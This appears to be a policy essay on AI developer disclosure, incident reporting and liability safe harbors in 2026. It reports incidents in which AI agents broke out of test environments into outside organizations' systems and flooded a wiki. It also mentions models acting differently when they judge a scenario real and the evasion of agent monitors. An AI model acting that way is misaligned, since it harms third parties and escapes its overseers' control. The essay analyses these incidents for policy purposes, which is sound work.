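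In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to add rules to SB 53, including a broader duty to notify. Fortune (2026) described this as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer less regulation. Lehane wrote that if a model under development breaks through another organization's security to access protected systems, the developer should have to notify that organization promptly. This would cover some incidents in which nobody was hurt. OpenAI might benefit if its competitors had to meet the same standard, as Arco did with cleaner gasoline, but that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

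### Compulsory audits and three federal bills

Illinois has gone further than California on audits. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditors check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. State officials can read the full reports, and the developer must publish a summary. An early version of California's SB 53 also required annual audits, but legislators removed the requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the law emerged weaker after lobbying by the tech industry.

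In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that also borrowed the idea of independent verification organizations. A federal center would license them, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The verifiers could see unredacted documents and interview staff, and the center could refer problems to the attorney general.

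By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which has become law. The news outlet Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones:

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
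| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions |

None of them would override stronger state laws, so California's verifiers and Illinois's audits could continue. But if every developer had to pass the same federal test, one that wanted to stand out would have to publish better results or accept stricter checks than the law required. Unlike the RISE Act, which would reduce the consequences for careless developers, the SAFE AI Act would also increase them, though most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

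### Can developers agree on safety?

A developer that delays a risky model on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't. But competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, even if their aim is safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

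Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help most if it distinguished between kinds of cooperation. Developers that tell one another how a model escaped its controls probably face less legal risk than those that agree on release dates. Lehane wants shared standards to cover both monitoring and "when development should slow or stop", and the second is much closer to an agreement to limit supply.

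A developer can give hazard evidence to a government agency without agreeing on anything with its competitors. The agency could remove names and pass on the lessons, as NASA does with pilots' reports. Such a program therefore wouldn't have to wait for an antitrust waiver.

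## How AI developers have used voluntary disclosure so far

AI developers already volunteer some information about their safety work, though outsiders have been able to check little of it.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. The government set up no way to check whether the companies followed through. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, and the whole team settled the quarter of answers on which the two disagreed.

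The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which signed last, scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. Companies did worst on these points:

| Commitment or practice | Result |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model | Average score 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
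| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Average score 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Testing for every risk that the commitments name | 2 of 16 companies |

The paper also gives the average for model weights as 22.9 percent, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks.

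A company that scored zero may have been doing the work without publishing it. Withholding details could be sensible for model weight security, since a detailed account of the defenses might help a thief. Other points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they produced neither. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

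The scores are therefore a better measure of willingness to publish than of safety effort. The "extroverts" that joined EPA's Performance Track would probably have scored well too.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also agreed to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It was unclear how they used the agreement. The institute found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

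### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models left the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models, including one it had not released, were responsible, and that it had run the test without some of its usual safeguards.

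OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that EU law required this report but may not require one in future cases. In the United States, the disclosure was arguably voluntary. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that state reporting laws covered the breach, because it injured nobody and might not count as evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe.

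The Record noted that OpenAI's first announcement did not say what data its models had accessed, or for how long. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts on other services, and a few more during other tests. In August it published a 37-page technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the report's disclosure that a monitoring tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity on June 27 and that they had let the test continue. OpenAI could probably have kept this embarrassing detail to itself, so publishing it is some evidence of candor.

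OpenAI also invited METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved. Three people spent a total of six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the reviewers' conclusions except where the report notes it. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June alert, so the review can be accurate about that week and still tell readers little about the months before it, just as customs officers learned little about a retailer's Asian suppliers by visiting Central America.

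OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic started the review on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, began notifying the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

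The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. Without Anthropic's announcement, the public might never have heard of them, whereas Hugging Face had reported its own breach before OpenAI came forward. But Anthropic had itself missed the earliest incident, which dated from April, for about three months.

Anthropic also presented its incidents in a favorable light. It described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and contrasted them with OpenAI's. It pointed out that its newest model had stopped after recognizing that its target was real, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. These claims may be true, but readers could not check them at the time. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing an outside review in which METR would see all the transcripts.

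Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, but outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer has done one.

### Incidents that outsiders revealed

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this the next day and acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks. A week later, other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

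| Incident | Who told the public first | Who checked the developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | METR and Redwood, for one week of events |
| Three organizations, from April | Anthropic | METR, in a review then under discussion |
| German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | The same researchers, from the wiki's edit history |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | OpenAI and the researchers disagree |

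OpenAI had said on July 28 that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach. That may well have been accurate, since nobody has shown that the wiki posts did measurable harm. But OpenAI's July statements did not mention the wiki, and it was outsiders who revealed the omission.

News outlets disagree about what OpenAI told the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the Commission as confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, and adds that OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki episode either. But TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, names a Commission spokesman who confirmed that a report on the wiki had arrived but wouldn't give its date. If OpenAI sent the report only after the researchers had published, the AI Office learned little from it beyond what was already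 in the news.

In mid-September, OpenAI published an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster, along with further cases of models taking unexpected actions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

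Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The AI Office's requests are a small example of this. The office had good reason to send them, and they aren't a punishment. But Anthropic received one about incidents it had uncovered itself, while a developer that hid a similar incident would have avoided one because the office wouldn't have known about it.

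### A claim that only governments could check

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication private. They couldn't safely prove this in public. They told the US government first and withheld the details.

Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the finding. Without that confirmation, the announcement would have been hard to judge, because AI companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful, and the public can't test a claim without its details.

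Suppose a skeptical reader thinks the claim is as likely to be exaggerated as true. If a company with an exaggerated finding would announce it as readily as a company with a real one, the reader learns nothing from the announcement. If the British agency would confirm 95 percent of real findings but only 5 percent of exaggerated ones, its confirmation would raise the reader's confidence from 50 percent to 95 percent. If it would instead confirm half of the exaggerated findings, the reader's confidence would rise only to 66 percent.

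The confidential check worked because the agency had the expertise to reject a bad claim and no AI models to sell. The public only had to trust the people who had seen the evidence. The confirmation would be less credible if the agency had simply accepted what the US government told it.

The check confirmed that the finding was real, but it didn't show that either company is careful. Telling the government before the public was the responsible choice, though a careless developer might have done the same to avoid blame for an attack. The flaws were in other people's algorithms, and finding them made the companies' models look impressive. The companies had much less to gain by reporting that their own models had broken into someone's systems. Judging whether a developer's staff will respond properly to the next alert also takes more than documents, which are enough for a cryptographer to check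 a mathematical result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access inside the companies, where evaluators have a better chance of observing safety effort.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Six METR staff members | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How much they can see | About as much as an employee | What falls within each organization's agreed scope |
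| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can change | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI has admitted more organizations, but Anthropic's terms for METR seem to give the evaluators more freedom. An agreed scope can exclude the most important events, as the August review's did. "Confidential information" could also cover almost anything a company hasn't published, so much depends on how OpenAI uses that power. A request for a delay matters most if a report would otherwise appear shortly before a product launch. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

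Readers can't see what a company has removed from a report. METR and Redwood addressed this simply in their August report by attaching a statement that separates redactions that protect a secret from those that would change the conclusions. A similar statement would be useful in every such report.

Inside access should be a good signal that a developer is careful, because a careless developer risks more by granting it. A developer that ignores alerts or skips tests has much more to fear from six people who can read its internal records than one that doesn't. A published safety policy is a weaker signal because careless developers can produce one about as easily as careful ones.

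Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. But those examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Evaluators who spend months alongside a company's employees may also start to adopt the employees' views, as the FAA's supervisor did at Southwest. METR now works inside both companies, which should help it judge what is normal, though confidentiality may limit what it can say about differences between them.

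### Are developers that disclose more also safer?

To answer this, researchers need a measure of safety that doesn't depend on what developers choose to publish. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, published a tracker in December 2026 that could serve as one. But even if such a tracker ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same order as their White House scores, that would be weak evidence of a link, because two unrelated rankings of three companies will match one time in six.

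Even a reliable ranking of models wouldn't measure how careful their developers are. A test of an agent's behavior doesn't show whether its developer has secured the test environment or whether anyone responds to an alert at night. Agents may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In Anthropic's incidents, one model stopped when it recognized that its target was real, while another reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

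Counting incidents would be worse, because it would penalize a developer for searching 141,006 test runs for incidents, just as it would penalize an airline whose pilots report everything. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest White House scores, and both later disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

The main obstacle to detecting a link between disclosure and safety is the small number of developers. Researchers would need about 30 companies to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly strong link (a correlation of 0.5), and only a handful build the most capable models. Those that disclose most also tend to be large and rich, which could itself make them safer or less safe. The record is also very short, because evaluators gained their inside access only in October and November. The disasters that regulators worry about most are too rare to show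 up in a few years of data.

A developer can also be open about hazards and still create too many of them. In November 2026, critics issued a public statement against Anthropic's approach to safety. In its July account of its own incidents, Anthropic had said it was cautiously optimistic that tighter monitoring and controls, and continued alignment work, could overcome this type of risk. More disclosure may not settle such a dispute, because people can agree on what happened in a company's tests and still disagree about whether it should build such models.

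## Would a safe harbor for hazard evidence separate careful AI developers?

If a developer volunteers evidence of a hazard, that evidence may be the strongest used against it in court. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that in US product liability cases, injured people can use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to show that it knew about a danger or could have foreseen it.

A safe harbor for hazard evidence would reduce that risk. A developer would give a government agency its own test results, incident records or research showing that a model can cause harm. In return, the law would limit how anyone could use that submission against the developer. Legislators could choose among three levels of protection:

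| Level | What the developer gains | What an injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Nobody can use its submission as evidence | Sue, and demand the original test records |
| Middle | The agency also waives penalties for violations it reports | Sue, and demand the original test records |
| Broad | Nobody can sue it over a hazard it reported | Very little |

The RISE Act comes close to the broad level. The narrow level leaves the developer fully liable for any harm its model causes, so it mainly removes the extra risk that comes from reporting.

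### Where the idea comes from

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what developers could report and to whom. Developers would tell only government how they train their models. They would give government, independent experts and other developers their test results, incidents, near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed some of its own.

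In a voluntary version of the scheme, developers could pay a bond when they join and get it back in installments for taking part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues suggest a liability safe harbor only for a version established by law, which could also penalize negligent or deliberate misreporting. The harbor would cover liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which sounds like the narrow or middle level, but the paper isn't explicit. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from the protection.

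The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, was more hesitant. Its *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, suggested only that the government might consider a safe harbor to help companies share safety information with one another. Few of those who sent comments discussed safe harbors. Some doubted that AI companies should have one for harm involving their systems, while a number wanted one for researchers. NTIA also quoted a warning from The Future Society about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to evade liability.

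In June 2025, experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They recommend a safe harbor for outside researchers, which they distinguish in a footnote from any protection for developers. Their chapter on incident reporting is closer to the present proposal. They warn that companies and professionals often fail to report even when the law requires it, and say that reporting may work better when combined with safe harbors or other incentives.

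Another suggestion is to exempt developers from some compulsory reporting if they do enough verifiable testing before release and publish a summary. This would reward developers for looking for hazards, which is sensible. But an exemption from reporting is an odd reward, because the developers that test most thoroughly would file the most useful reports later.

These three works present liability protection mainly as a way to obtain evidence about hazards, rather than to find out which developers are careful. Whether a safe harbor would also separate careful developers from careless ones depends on what a report reveals about the developer that files it.

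### Careful developers have more bad news

A careful developer has fewer hazards but looks harder for them, so it may well have more to report. Suppose half of 100 developers are careful, and hazards exist at 50 percent of the careful ones and 80 percent of the careless ones. Suppose also that a careful developer with a hazard has an 80 percent chance of finding it, and a careless one has a 20 percent chance.

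| | Careful developers | Careless developers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 50 |
| Have a hazard | 25 | 40 |
| Find it | 20 | 8 |
| Have a hazard they haven't found | 5 | 32 |

If developers share everything they find, the agency receives 28 reports, 20 of them from careful developers. A report therefore raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 71 percent. Of the 72 developers that file no report, 30 are careful, so not reporting lowers the chance to 42 percent. Careful developers file two and a half times as many reports as careless ones, even though careless developers have more than six times as many undiscovered hazards.

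A report doesn't always make it more likely that the developer is careful, though. If careless developers found half of their hazards, they would file 20 reports too, and a report wouldn't help an agency tell the two groups apart. If careful developers prevented hazards so well that only 10 percent had one, they would file four reports and careless developers would file eight. The chance that a developer was careful would then drop to 33 percent once it filed a report. An agency can't interpret a report without knowing roughly how hard the developer looked for hazards.

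Careless developers can also file trivial reports without losing anything. If every one of them does, the agency receives 70 reports, only 20 of them from careful developers. Unless the agency can tell trivial reports from serious ones, learning that a developer filed a report then lowers the chance that it is careful to 29 percent.

In that case, every silent developer is careful, which can't last. Careless developers would notice that silence looked better, or careful developers with nothing to report would start filing trivial reports. If everyone always files something, the agency learns nothing from a report, and the chance that the developer who filed it is careful stays at 50 percent.

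### The case for sorting

Supporters can argue that a careful developer would benefit more from the harbor. Suppose that joining costs any developer $3 million a year in staff and outside checks, and that protection is worth $10 million for each real hazard it reports. A careful developer with a 40 percent chance of having a hazard to report would expect $4 million worth of protection, which exceeds the cost, so it joins. A careless one with a 16 percent chance would expect only $1.6 million worth, so it stays out. Bommasani and colleagues expect that publishing and verifying safety measures would create a "race to the top", and Kolt and colleagues expect scrutiny to push less cautious developers to invest more in safety.

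But protection from lawsuits, like relief from inspections, is worth most to firms with the most to hide. If a careless developer's hazards expose it to three times as much liability as a careful developer's, protecting each report is worth $30 million to the careless developer. Its expected gain rises to $4.8 million, so it joins too.

A second problem is that the safe harbor would partly reward developers for having hazards, because it rewards them for each hazard they report. By the same arithmetic, a careful developer that halved its chance of having a hazard by training its models better would also halve its expected benefit from the harbor.

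### The case that it would reward good publicity

Critics can reply that developers would report the hazards that make their models look powerful and not report the embarrassing ones. A developer could also tell customers that it shares its hazard evidence with the government, and the customers would have no way to check what it had shared.

The damage this does depends partly on whether customers can use incomplete information. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people, who judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent.

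Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was always high for good systems but also high for a third of the bad ones. The label's value depended on how many bad systems there were:

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high label was good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions from seeing labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
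| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Participants who saw labels didn't use AI more often, but they chose better systems when they did. A final group of 30 faced nine bad systems and one good one, and saw both accuracy and data quality, which together were enough to identify the good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw no labels. But they used AI for only 58 percent of their decisions, perhaps because they were overconfident or preferred to stay in control.

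So partial disclosure can help customers a good deal, as long as most products are sound. But the experiment's labels were more reliable than hazard reports would be. A low label always identified a bad system, and nobody could fake or withhold a label, whereas in the earlier example neither a report nor silence is conclusive. Erlei and colleagues also fixed prices in advance and included no sellers, so their results can't show whether disclosure would make developers more careful.

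### Information without sorting

A third view is that the agency should want reports from careful and careless developers alike, as the FAA does. In the example, full sharing reveals 28 of the 65 hazards. A careless developer's report is as useful as a careful developer's for fixing the hazard and warning others. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards, often works on other developers' models too, so a single report could protect the users of several models.

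This seems the strongest case for the harbor because it doesn't depend on guessing developers' costs or motives. But it requires the agency not to treat a report as evidence of good character, and to stop developers from advertising it that way.

It also casts some doubt on the rule that only contributors should receive information. The rule gives developers a reason to join, but those that stay out may most need the warnings, and their users would suffer much of the harm. The agency could keep the rule for routine lessons and warn everyone about severe hazards.

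### Deliberate ignorance and trivial reports

A developer may avoid testing its model for fear of what it might find. Suppose a test costs $1 million and there is a 50 percent chance that the model has a hazard. An undetected hazard will cost the developer $6 million in damages on average. If the developer finds the hazard, it can fix the model for $2 million, but the test results will help people the model has already hurt win another $4 million.

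Skipping the test costs the developer $3 million on average and running it costs $4 million, so the developer skips it. If a safe harbor keeps the results out of court, running the test costs only $2 million on average, and the developer runs it. Injured people lose nothing in this case, because without the safe harbor there would have been no test results for them to use. If the developer would have tested anyway, as many careful developers would, injured people lose the use of those results in court.

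To have this effect, the safe harbor would have to cover the developer's own records as well as the copy it sends to the agency. The narrow level of protection doesn't cover those records. Legislators would have to decide whether the extra testing is worth the evidence that injured people would lose.

A safe harbor doesn't remove every reason to avoid looking for hazards. If finding the hazard would also cause a launch delay costing $10 million, testing would cost the developer $7 million on average even with the safe harbor. The law can respond by requiring certain tests. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter developers from testing rigorously, so a law that imposes that duty should also specify a minimum amount of testing.

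Firms mostly used EPA's Audit Policy to disclose paperwork violations, and a safe harbor for hazard evidence could attract similarly trivial reports. The agency can grade reports to filter these out. Suppose careless developers report any real hazard they find and otherwise file something trivial, and the agency recognizes 90 percent of the trivial reports. About 62 percent of the reports that still look serious will then come from careful developers, so the reports will keep most of their value for identifying those developers.

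But grading takes expert staff. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyberattacks will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. They recommend starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms and expanding it later. A short list would reduce trivial reports, but it would also miss hazards nobody has thought of yet, and learning about those is among the best reasons for having the program.

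### Immunity for known dangers

The most serious objection is that a developer could report a hazard, keep selling the model and claim protection when somebody gets hurt. Southwest did something similar when it disclosed its missed inspections and kept flying the aircraft.

A safe harbor should protect the report of a hazard but not the developer's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes conditional protection for companies that discover problems through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. If a developer reports a flaw in March and has done nothing about it by June, a person injured by the flaw in June should be able to prove that the developer knew about it.

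This rule brings back some of the legal risk that the harbor was meant to remove, but only for developers that don't act. The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows how to fix a hazard. A developer can't promise to eliminate jailbreaks, for example. In these cases, the law could accept other responses, such as restricting who can use the model or warning customers, as long as the developer acts before a deadline.

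### Too few firms

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide which one wrote it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to infer the company from the tests the report describes. They would give government the names and anonymize only what other developers and experts see.

Having few leading AI developers is also an advantage, because an agency with enough expert staff could examine all of them. OSHA wants careful worksites to identify themselves because it can't visit millions of them. An AI agency with that staff would have less need than the other agencies did for a program that separates careful firms from careless ones.

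A regulator could also learn from repeated reviews of the same developer. Suppose that, as in the example, a careful developer has a 40 percent chance of reporting a hazard in each review and a careless one has a 16 percent chance. If a developer reports nothing in five reviews in a row, the chance that it is careful falls from 50 to 16 percent. This calculation treats the reviews as independent, which is optimistic, because a developer that misses a hazard once will often miss it again for the same reason. Even so, the regulator should visit a company that keeps releasing more powerful models but has reported no hazards for a long time.

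### Secrecy and public checking

A safe harbor that keeps reports confidential could leave the public worse informed than it is now. NTIA observed that people harmed by AI often can't prove it or don't realize an AI system was involved, and that better information would help them bring claims. Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to identify harms.

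A common compromise is to publish a summary and give the details to people who can protect them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that developers use for their own research and engineering. It proposes that developers disclose, for example, how long these models work without human steering and what share of changes to the developers' training systems human experts review. Sensitive details would go to regulators and trusted third parties, and some facts could become public after a delay.

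Charnock and colleagues concede that this can't remove the risk that a regulator will find a developer's practices concerning. The developer bears that risk, but everyone else benefits from it. The weakness of the compromise is that the developer writes the summary. The agency could instead publish its own, giving the type of hazard, the date of the report and whether the developer has fixed the problem. It should also let outside researchers publish what they discover independently, so that a developer can't keep a hazard secret by reporting it first.

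### A precedent in cybersecurity

The closest American precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or with one another, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A safe harbor for AI developers would need similar antitrust protection if they shared evidence directly with each other.

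A company that shares signs of an attack is usually describing what somebody else did to it, while a developer that shares hazard evidence is describing a defect in its own product. The developer therefore has more to lose by sharing and more to gain from immunity, so the success of the 2015 law would be only weak evidence that an AI harbor would work. The law also isn't designed to identify careful companies.

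Its protections expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods. The latest renewal lasts until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

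Members of both parties support a long renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. He wants to add a ban on government pressure over speech on social media, an issue that has little to do with whether sharing works.

Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. His impression comes mainly from companies that were already committed to sharing, so it may understate the effect.

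Uncertainty about whether legal protection will last would probably matter more for AI, because someone could sue over a hazard years after the developer reported it. A developer will be reluctant to rely on protection that may lapse in the next budget dispute. Congress could let the program expire for new reports while permanently protecting reports already made.

Daniel thinks the existing law could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, though he would like it to mention threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. But those are still attacks by outsiders, and the law would probably not cover a test in which a model deceived its own developer.

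### Checking how hard developers look

If the agency wants the safe harbor to separate careful developers from careless ones as well as gather information, it has to measure how hard each developer searches for hazards, which is uncertain from the reports alone. Random audits could measure this. Auditors would choose a model or a month without warning, read the underlying test records and compare them with the developer's reports.

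Auditors can also search for hazards themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A single exercise like this can't show whether a developer is careless, since a skilled attacker will find something almost anywhere. But if auditors ran the same exercise at every leading developer, they could compare what they found with what each developer already knew.

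A more direct method would be to plant a harmless flaw and see whether the developer finds it. At the detection rates in the example, finding one planted flaw would raise the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 80 percent, and finding three out of three would raise it to 98 percent. A real hazard report raises it only to 71 percent, because careless developers are more likely to have a hazard in the first place. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, or developers would learn to look only for planted flaws.

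### Making concealment expensive

A developer that hides a finding should lose its protection. As with faked compliance, the penalty has to be larger if audits rarely expose hidden findings.

Withdrawing protection from everything a developer has ever reported might be enough to deter a company with a long record of serious reports, but it would hardly deter a new member or one that had reported only trivia. The law would therefore also need fines, or a bond like the one Kolt and colleagues propose. The penalty should apply to concealment and not to honest mistakes, because a developer that misses a hazard despite a serious search has done what the program requires.

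### Rewarding repairs

Rewarding developers for reporting hazards also rewards them for having hazards. The agency should instead give credit for fixing hazards. This would solve part of the problem, particularly if a developer got no credit for a flaw it should have caught before release.

A safe harbor might also correct a weakness in the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to competing businesses. The company may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. The paper covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, where the gap between the developer's and the public's gains from safety is probably larger.

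The agency can also learn more about a developer from its repairs than from its reports. Suppose that a careful developer fixes a reported hazard on time in 90 percent of cases and a careless one in 30 percent. Even if both report hazards so readily that reports don't help tell them apart, repairs still would. Starting from even odds, a timely repair raises the chance that the developer is careful to 75 percent, and a missed deadline lowers it to about 13 percent. The agency would have to retest the model to confirm each repair, because a developer can train a model to pass the test that exposed a flaw without removing the flaw.
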